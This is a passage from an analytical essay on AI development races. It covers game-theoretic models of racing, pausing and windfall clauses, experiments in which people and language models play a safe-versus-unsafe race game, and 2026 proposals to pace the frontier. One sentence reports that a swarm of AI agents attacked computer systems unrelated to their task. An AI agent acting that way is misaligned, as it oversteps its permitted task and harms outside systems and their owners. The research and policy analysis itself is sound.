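Labs race harder in a short takeoff because delay protects them less. Gan sets the risk at 75 percent for every takeoff length when research takes half the compute. A short takeoff spreads the same risk over fewer months, so each additional month with a dangerous model is worse. At that research share, the extra exposure from a month's delay adds 6.4 percent to cumulative hazard in a 9-month takeoff and 2.6 percent in an 18-month one. The benefit from extra learning is nearly the same in both (11.0 and 10.8 percent). The net value of a month's delay is therefore only 4.6 percent in the shorter takeoff, well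 below the 8.25 percent at which a lab would stop speeding up.

The risk is slightly lower in a 9-month takeoff than in a 12-month one, even though labs spend 95 percent on research in both. Moving from 50 to 95 percent saves them 2 months in the 9-month takeoff and 2.6 in the 12-month one. Each month saved also adds less danger in the shorter takeoff, because the labs avoid more exposure by finishing early.

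In both models, a shorter race leads to less caution, but for different reasons. In Han and colleagues' model, a prize that is near matters more than the income earned along the way. In Gan's, the prize stays the same size, but another month of delay adds less safety.

### Is a month's lead worth the same in every takeoff?

Holding κ constant assumes that a one-month lead changes the odds by the same factor whether takeoff lasts 9 months or 36. Gan does this because κ describes how the market rewards a head start, which need not depend on the length of takeoff. That is plausible if customers care mainly about who reaches the market first, but less so if they care how much better the leader's model is, because a month covers four times as much of a 9-month takeoff as of a 36-month one.

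The last column of the table allows for this by setting κ to 0.15 at 9 months and 0.0375 at 36 months. The results for the shortest takeoffs do not change, because the labs are already at the ceiling. In the longest, labs cut research to about 12 percent of their compute, and the risk falls from 66 to about 45 percent. The difference in risk between the 9-month and 36-month takeoffs grows from 11 to about 32 percentage points. If faster progress also shortens leads, as in Kokotajlo's corrected model, κ could rise without making a typical lead any more decisive.

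Gan also takes the opposite approach and chooses a new κ for each takeoff length so that labs always spend 50 percent on research. This requires a κ of 0.075 at 18 months, 0.085 at 24 and 0.096 at 36. The increase comes from the method and doesn't mean that leads become more valuable in long takeoffs. At 50 percent research, the value of a month rises from 8.3 percent in an 18-month takeoff to 10.4 percent in a 36-month one, because an extra month adds less exposure. Labs would therefore slow down in the longer takeoff, so keeping them at 50 percent requires a stronger reward for speed. This method also fixes the risk at 75 percent for every length, so the results cannot show how takeoff length affects risk.

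If takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, labs won't choose to put 50 percent of their effort into research at any value of κ. In a 9-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks when labs put 16 percent into research and falls as they put in more. A lab whose rivals were at 50 percent would do better by putting in either almost nothing or the maximum.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk both come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as illustrations. The range of takeoff lengths is reasonable. Gan cites AI Futures forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months for the same stretch, although their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

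The assumed risk matters more. If it were 25 percent at full speed, the value of a month would be only 1.7 percent, and a κ of about 0.01 would be enough to make labs spend half their compute on research. At that κ, a year's lead would multiply the odds of winning by only about 1.1. If the risk were below about 12 percent, labs would spend more than half their compute on research even if speed did nothing to help them win, because they are impatient and each bears only part of the danger. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff. A lab that believed those figures would have little reason to slow down in a takeoff of any length.

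A shorter takeoff could also do harm by giving researchers fewer months to solve safety problems. Gan's results don't show this effect, because Gan adjusts the danger so that all five takeoffs start with the same 75 percent risk. The later differences in risk come entirely from how the labs react.

Gan's model fixes the safety budget, which is its most important limitation for studying safety effort. Labs choose only how fast to go, and the compute for extra speed always comes from what they use to serve customers. Serving customers earns a lab nothing in the model, so a lab that could choose freely would move that compute into safety. Real companies need the revenue, and when they are short of chips they may take some from safety research instead.

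Gan tests the effect of forcing every lab to spend more on safety. When the safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, labs learn about 1.6 times as fast and raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls to 54 percent. In the same equations, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if labs had not sped up, so the speedup cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

Another simplification is that each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff. A real lab could move quickly through the early months, when its models are less dangerous, and slow down near the end. This would be much easier in a three-year takeoff than in a nine-month one, because the lab would have more time to notice the danger and change its plans.

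### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

In two experiments published in 2026, people and language models played a version of Han and colleagues' race. Neither experiment varied the length of the race, so the results show how players behave in a short race but not how making it shorter would change their behavior.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the task. Each person ran a fictional company against one competitor. In every round, each side chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each round paid from 0.6 to 2.4, the same as in the distant race. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2.

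Every race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. A player could earn at most about 22 over nine rounds, so the prize was near in Han and colleagues' sense. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback depended on how often the player had chosen unsafe development, and its maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent in different groups.

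| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices predicted by an imitation model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed Fernández Domingos and Han's model with players who nearly always copy whoever earns more. People were far less sensitive to risk than predicted, and Fernández Domingos and Han could match people's behaviour only by assuming much weaker imitation and more random experimentation. This is a reason to doubt the sharp limits in Han and colleagues' theory, such as the switch to caution at 78 percent.

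Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices in the race, but those attitudes did not.

Their other findings come from exploring the data afterwards. The clearest is that a player's odds of playing unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had done so in the previous round, so reciprocity can apparently spread unsafe play as well as safe play.

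The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant, and not significant once first-round choices were excluded. Among players who had themselves just played unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to do so again. Leads also result partly from earlier unsafe choices, so the data cannot cleanly separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player there.

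### What do language models do in the same race?

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game under the same rules. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 percent. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

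The models also responded to risk very differently. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum setback risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level of risk. Only 20 players per model faced each level of risk in these baseline tests, so small differences mean little, but the difference between these two models is large.

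Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose unsafe development. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that followers take more risks. But when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). When the prompt did not describe an executive, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 84 to 87 percent of the time in every position. As with people, some players may have been in the lead because of earlier unsafe moves.

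Some choices made by the seven models in the main comparison may also reflect confusion about the race rather than strategy. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues quizzed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models.

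Instructions made the largest difference. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models tested this way. Human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

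## When is holding back in a racer's own interest?

Besides taking more care or slowing down, a racer can stop. Many people who worry about AI want the leading companies and states to stop together. Critics reply that no racer would keep to such a pause, because whoever broke it would win. Whether they are right depends on what a racer would do if it were sure its rival had stopped.

### Two games

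An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, uses nuclear weapons to illustrate the two possibilities. Suppose building the weapons costs a country 1, and a country can take 2 from its rival if it alone has them. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

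Countries A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether or not B builds. It gets 1 instead of 0 if B refrains, and −1 instead of −2 if B builds. The same is true of B, so both build and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built.

Firing the weapons is a different game. Suppose that either country can retaliate after an attack, but that a first strike weakens the retaliation.

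| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

A does best to match B, whether B refrains or strikes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, and both countries prefer the one in which neither strikes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to pause needs penalties, because each side gains by cheating even if it is certain that the other will comply. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if the other complies, so the difficulty is being sure that the other will.

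### How likely must a catastrophe be?

The post replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no parallel in AI. He wrote that a country can build a bomb without using it, but that making superhuman AI and "firing" it are the same act. He thought a racer would therefore hold back only if it put the chance of doom well above 50 percent.

In the post's model, two evenly matched racers each get 0 if both pause. A racer that wins with a safe AI gains *V*, and its rival loses *V*. With probability *q*, the winner's AI causes a catastrophe and each racer loses *D*. The last two columns of the table use *V* = 1 and *D* = 9.

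| What happens | Racer's expected payoff | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −*qD* | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Its rival builds alone | −(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* | −1.4 | −2.6 |

Building alone is worse than a mutual pause if *qD* > (1 − *q*)*V*, or equivalently if *q* > *V*/(*V* + *D*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below this threshold and a stag hunt when it is above. Ash's threshold of 50 percent is correct only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

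The formula does not include the loser's payoff because a racer deciding whether to break a mutual pause is comparing building alone with continuing to pause, and it does not lose to its rival in either case. Fear of losing therefore cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already called the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They argued that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) still models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing always makes a country less secure. That measure leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which makes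 the race a stag hunt in the post.

The 10 percent threshold is only partly reassuring, because both racers have to put the risk above it. If one puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5, the optimist will build, and the pessimist will then do better by building too. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given figures of 10 percent or more, which may only just meet the threshold when *D* = 9*V*.

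Some racers may also have more to gain than in the example. A reader of the post pointed out that superintelligence could save its builders from dying of old age. For them, *V* might be close to *D*, and the threshold close to 50 percent. The post's author thought that few government officials reason this way but that heads of AI companies might.

The post's model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, which may make restraint look harder than it is. Under that assumption, a racer adds no danger by joining a race that its rival has already started. But both racers might instead finish and run their systems, each with its own independent risk *q*. Pausing would then be the best choice whatever the rival did if *q* were above *V*/*D*, which is 11 percent in the example.

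At very low risk, the racers may not want a pause. If the loser of a safe race ended up no worse off than under a pause, both racers would prefer to race whenever *q* was below about 5 percent. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The human experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han had the same structure within each round, where two careless players earned more than two careful ones. Over the whole race, two careful players came out ahead only if the maximum risk of a setback was above about 13 percent. So the people who played unsafe in the 10 percent group were not in a dilemma, because both players did better when both were careless.

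### How much trust does a pause need?

The loser's payoff matters again when a racer is unsure what its rival will do. If the rival pauses, a racer gains *qD* − (1 − *q*)*V* by pausing too, because it avoids a bad gamble. If the rival builds, pausing gives up an even chance of winning, which lowers the racer's expected payoff by 1 − *q* times half the gap between winning and losing. The worse it is to lose, the more confident a racer must be that its rival will pause before pausing itself.

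The post does not include this calculation, but it follows from the same payoffs. The table shows how sure a racer must be that its rival will pause, again with *V* = 1 and *D* = 9.

| Payoff from losing to a safe AI | *q* = 12% | *q* = 20% | *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than a pause) | 69% | 29% | 15% |
| −1 (as in the post) | 81% | 44% | 26% |
| −9 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 96% | 80% | 64% |

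All nine cases are stag hunts, so both racers would prefer to pause together. At a risk of 20 percent, a government that fears defeat as much as extinction needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival will pause before pausing itself, while one that would lose nothing by coming second needs to be only 29 percent sure. A smaller advantage for the winner therefore makes a pause easier to reach, even though it does not change the threshold.

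### Pauses that still produce a winner

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the winner's advantage *W* affects the threshold. Pausing in this model means taking full precautions while staying in the contest. If two equal states both pause, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the winner's AI is safe. When uncertainty about what superintelligence requires is low (0.1 on their scale), a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 percent.

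Breaking the pause thus turns some losses into wins, each worth *W*. In the LessWrong post, nobody wins during a pause, so there are no losses to avoid.

The next table applies their formulas to two equal states at that level of uncertainty, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

| *W* | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is above |
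|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, three of which are separated by two thresholds. Above the higher threshold, both states pause without needing to trust each other ("harmony"). Between the two thresholds, they are in a stag hunt ("trust"). Below the lower one, both race ("preemption").

The fourth outcome, "subversion", occurs only when the two states are unequal. Suppose *W* = 1, *C* = 2, and one state is 0.3 ahead on the capability scale. The leader would win 95 percent of the time if both paused, so it has little to gain from taking risks and pauses whatever its rival does. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent by racing, and at *C* = 2 it accepts the danger. Two equal states with the same *C* would be in a stag hunt. A large lead can therefore make the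 leader more cautious and still prevent a mutual pause.

Which model fits depends on the kind of pause. A permanent ban resembles the post's model, since nobody expects to win later. But many proposed pauses are temporary. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, called for a prohibition until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public supported developing it. States that expect the race to resume will care who is likely to win it, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

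The model probably understates the temptation to cheat, though. In it, a state that has halted completely still wins 18 percent of the time against an equal rival that is racing. If racing against a halted rival guaranteed victory, a mutual pause at *W* = 1 would require *C* to be above 2.3 instead of 1.6, and no value of *C* would make a state pause alone.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. This is good evidence of concern, but we can infer little from it about how governments would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival, which is what *C* measures.

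The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues also assumes that one of two countries will always develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each country either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates. The first to finish receives *A* and the other receives *B*, and if either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Each country has an even chance of finishing first if both move at the same pace. A country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*.

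A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. The gain grows with the winner's advantage, *W*, because *A* − *B* equals *W* times *A*. If *x* is 20 percent and *c* is a fifth of *A*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when *W* is above 0.67.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. If each country will accelerate for good once it has seen the other do so, the first to accelerate has better odds for only one round. When progress before AGI brings the same benefits at either pace, restraint holds as long as *c* is larger than the gain from accelerating times the chance that AGI arrives in that round. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development brings greater benefits before AGI.

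In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds dangers that accumulate during the race, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### When the rival will deploy anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, December 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion because it starts with a race already under way. Tan gives the players no way to reach a world in which nobody deploys, and in his main case the winner takes everything.

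Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a safe AI is worth 2 to the player that deploys first. Deploying lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe lowers both players' payoffs by 10. The player that deploys first then expects 1.6 − 2 − 1 = −1.4, while the player that lets its rival go first expects −2. Each player would therefore rather deploy first, even at an expected loss, than let its rival do so.

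With these numbers, deploying first beats coming second once safe AI is worth more than 1.25, but it has a positive expected value only above 3.75. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 instead of 10, the upper limit would rise to 26.25 and the lower limit would stay the same.

The shared harm cancels out in the LessWrong post, as it does in Tan's comparison. If a racer's rival is building, the racer gains (1 − *q*)*V* by building too, however large *D* is. Tan's result therefore describes the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt and does not rule out a good one. Tan makes a similar distinction when he notes that the RAND model covers the choice players face before a race begins.

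This affects what to expect from a "warning shot", an AI accident that alarms everyone without ending the race. Tan predicts such an accident would not slow the racers unless it led governments to change the payoffs. In the post's model, the same accident could raise *q* above the threshold and turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Tan is right if the racers have no way to stop together, but a frightening accident may persuade them to look for one.

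Fear of a catastrophe can even make a racer speed up if it thinks its AI is safer than its rival's. If it gives its own AI a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's a 70 percent chance, it believes that deploying first cuts the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. If a catastrophe would lower its payoff by 10, that reduction makes deploying first worth an extra 2. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

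His main result depends heavily on winner-take-all payoffs. If the second-place player received a quarter of the AI's value (*W* = 0.67), nobody in the example would deploy just to avoid losing unless safe AI was worth at least 2.5. With an equal split, nobody would do so no matter how much safe AI was worth.

### Stopping first

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what two such firms would do without an agreement.

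Each firm in the model advances its technology until it stops for good. Development risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. After a firm stops, it still earns from the technology it has, but its rival's progress reduces those earnings.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can only go so far. At some level of technology, the danger is great enough that a firm would stop if it knew its rival had stopped for good. A firm that stops at that level can therefore count on its rival to stop too, and neither goes further. They may still take considerable risks before stopping, because the leading firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

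This limit can disappear when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, taking their unit of time as a year, continued racing has a 63 percent chance of causing a disaster within the first year. Each firm's expected payoff is 10 times current annual profit if both stop now, 1.18 times if both race forever, and 0.74 times if it stops while its rival never does. Racing forever is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

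Any serious monitoring would meet the fifteen-year limit. The limit is this long because endless racing is almost worthless in the example, so a firm will stop first even if it has only a small chance of surviving until its rival notices. Faster detection still leaves a milder problem, because each firm would like the other to stop first. Both therefore race too long, by a time comparable to the detection delay.

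Doubt about the rival is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. For the same example, the table shows how confident each firm must be that its rival is rational.

| Average time to detect a stop | Both firms can stop together above | Endless racing is no longer an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 15 months | 10.9% | 12.6% |

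Faster detection lowers the confidence a firm needs to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces the disadvantage of racing until the rival has verifiably stopped, which undermines a plan to stop on the same day. At a confidence of 10 percent, the firms could stop together with a two-year detection delay but not with a 15-month one. Restraint becomes possible again once the delay is under about 10 months.

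### Pausing and starting again

AI companies can restart a project they have paused. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

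Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 per unit of time when it races and its rival stands still, and shrinks at a rate of 1 when only the rival races. Safety research advances half as fast as the firms can, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not.

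In the middle range, pacing also depends on how long a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them. At a hazard of 0.75 and with the discount rate from one of their examples, pacing is sustainable only if the delay between development and deployment is less than about three-quarters of the time a firm racing alone would take to double its profit. With a longer delay, a firm can build too large a lead before its rival responds. If the hazard is above 1, pacing is sustainable whatever the delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm whose progress is hidden.

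Anthropic and OpenAI have kept some models internal. A company that releases its best model months late may be acting cautiously, but its rivals cannot tell whether it has slowed down.

### What a short takeoff would change

None of these papers varies the length of takeoff, so its effects have to be inferred from their formulas. The RAND model comes closest, because in it restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive in the current round. A round can represent the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond, and AGI can represent whatever system decides the race.

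Suppose that rivals take three months to notice and respond when one racer speeds up. The chance that the race ends within those months might be a third in a short takeoff and a twelfth in a long one. If accelerating alone gains the racer 0.3 when the race ends before rivals respond, the expected gain is 0.1 in the short takeoff and 0.025 in the long one. If the added danger lowers the racer's payoff by 0.05 in either case, restraint would fail in the short takeoff and hold in the long one. Faster monitoring or a quicker response, including the threat of sabotage, could restore restraint in the short takeoff.

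*Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports the same conclusion if safety research does not keep up. Suppose firms can develop capabilities twice as fast, while safety research continues at its old speed and the hazard stays at 0.75. The cutoffs rise from 0.5 and 1 to 1.5 and 3, and the firms can no longer sustain pacing. If safety research also doubled its speed, the cutoffs would be 1 and 2, still too high for pacing at that hazard. The firms could sustain pacing only if faster progress also made it more dangerous to be ahead of safety research.

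*Racing to Ruin* implies that the 15-year limit on detection stays the same if profits, their erosion and the danger all change twice as fast. With a two-year delay, the confidence needed to rule out endless racing falls from 17.4 to 15.5 percent, because racing has become less attractive. But a firm that stops first is more exposed while it waits for its rival to notice. With a three-month delay, the chance of a disaster in that time rises from 20 to 33 percent.

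The other two models don't represent time, so a short takeoff affects their results only by changing their inputs. It would probably raise *W* if the leader kept its progress private. For two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model, raising *W* from 0.5 to 1 increases the *C* needed for a stable pause from 0.3 to 1.6. A short takeoff could also raise the risk of catastrophe, since researchers would have less time to make AI safe. In the LessWrong post's model, a higher risk favours a pause and reduces the trust it requires. But governments would also have less time to build that trust, and inspectors who need a year to set up would be of little use in a nine-month takeoff.

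Restraint is hardest to enforce at the end of a race, because the threat of later retaliation loses its force. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Tan expects a similar problem even with perfect verification. A racer can be careful while inspections show that its rival is far from deployment, but it may rush out an unsafe system of its own once they show that the rival is close. He argues for this "breakout" informally and does not derive it, because his model includes no inspections.

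## Which rules would change what winners and losers get?

Companies and governments could reduce the pressure to race before the final stage by agreeing to share the prize, slow every racer down or publish their research. Another proposal is to lengthen one side's lead until it has time to be careful.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is an AI company's promise to donate a large part of its profits to good causes if they ever become extremely large. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly for the sake of fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to the 2013 racing model and finds that it could also improve safety by lowering the winner's advantage, *W*.

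A donation does the same good whichever company makes it, so the only advantage of winning is the profit that the winner keeps. Suppose the winner gives away a share *t* of its profits, and each company values a donated dollar at a fraction *v* of a dollar of its own. The clause then multiplies *W* by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *t* + *tv*). The table shows the risk of catastrophe when *W* starts at 1 and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the follower's.

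| Share of profits pledged | Companies value donations as much as profits | They value them half as much | They don't value them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 0% | 40% | 80% |

The clause fails in the last column because the loser gains nothing from the donations, so winning is still the only outcome worth anything, even though it is worth less than before. If companies also fear the catastrophe itself, a smaller prize makes them more careful. When a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), pledging half the profits lowers the risk from 60 to 40 percent, even if the companies don't value the donations.

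Companies may also gain by signing. Suppose two companies don't yet know which will be ahead, and *W* = 1. Without a clause, the risk of catastrophe in the model is 67 percent, and each company's expected payoff is 0.17 of the value of a safe win. If both pledge 80 percent and value donations half as much as profits, the risk falls to 30 percent and the expected payoff rises to 0.35. With five companies, it rises from 0.03 to 0.20. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company gives up anything by signing first, but a single holdout can block it.

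A company that is already far ahead has less reason to sign. In the two-company example, a leader would refuse once its lead exceeded 0.6, because it could then be at least 60 percent safe and still keep everything.

It is also unclear who would collect the money. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A court can enforce the clause against a company that still depends on customers, banks and a functioning government, but not against one that has captured the government. No court has that power over states. The clause is therefore most credible in a long takeoff, when *W* is probably smaller. If nobody expects the winner to pay, the promise won't make anyone more careful during the race.

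### Slowing everyone down

A research rule that applies to all labs leaves the prize unchanged but limits what they may do to win it. Gan compares three labs that race with three that must all devote the same small share of their compute to capability research. Racing labs devote 50 percent, while the best share for the labs as a group is 0.06 percent. At that share, takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent.

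| Limit on capability research | Risk if one lab follows it | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% of compute | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |

One lab adopting the limit alone achieves less than a third of what the limit would achieve if it bound every lab. At 0.06 percent, the lab removes nearly all of its own third of the danger, which would lower the total risk to 61 percent if its rivals carried on as before. The rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent because speed wins them slightly less once a competitor has fallen far behind, and their slowing accounts for the remaining four points.

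In the model, a voluntary agreement among all three labs to slow down would not hold. At the slow pace, another month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percent, but a racing lab will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 8.3 percent. Each lab would therefore speed up again unless someone could punish it for doing so.

The 6 percent figure is for a near-halt lasting almost six years, which few governments or companies have proposed. If the rule may delay AI by at most a year, the best limit is 7.7 percent of compute and the risk is 47 percent. That is still a large improvement, but the risk remains high.

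These reductions depend on how much safety researchers learn during the delay. Gan sets the rate of learning to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the result is not independent evidence that delay works. But the result is not very sensitive to the exact rate. The risk under the best common rule is 7.4 percent if learning is a quarter slower and 3.5 percent if it is twice as fast.

A rule that slows every racer could also make a lead less decisive, because a lead of fixed length is a smaller share of a longer takeoff. But if the rule takes effect midway and halves both racers' speed, the follower also needs twice as long to catch up. The leader's advantage then shrinks only if the follower uses the extra time to copy or steal the leader's methods.

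### Pacing proposals in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, on the grounds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not call for an immediate slowdown.

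The AI Futures Project went further that August in *How to Pace the US Frontier*, which Gan's scenario draws on. Under its "safety-case" regime, independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's AI, and the government would cap that risk. The project judged that this would cut the risk in its worked example from 75 to about 40 percent. Unlike a limit on research, a cap on risk lets a company go faster if it can show that its methods are safer. But assessors would have to measure a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

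Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

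Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve itself. Meanwhile, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because leading American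 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With Gan's value of κ, however, a six-week delay lowers a lab's chance of winning against two equal rivals only from 33 to 31 percent.

Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's own. If a company trained six models during takeoff and had to wait for each one, waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter because the company could keep using older models for research while it waited.

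Critics doubt that the industry should set its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, so an equal slowdown would preserve its position, although this does not make the proposal wrong. Karpf's newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), makes a more serious objection to comparing embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose severe penalties, whereas a company can ignore an evaluator it has invited in. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this objection.

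Competition law is another obstacle. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Gan suggests distinguishing limits on research from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies that meet to discuss when to train their next models could easily also discuss what to charge for them. A limit set and enforced by a regulator would avoid much of that danger.

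### Publishing everything

If Gan's labs all published their capability findings immediately, they would slow down as much as under the best common rule, without any limit on their research. They would all work from the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead, and each would win the prize a third of the time however hard it worked.

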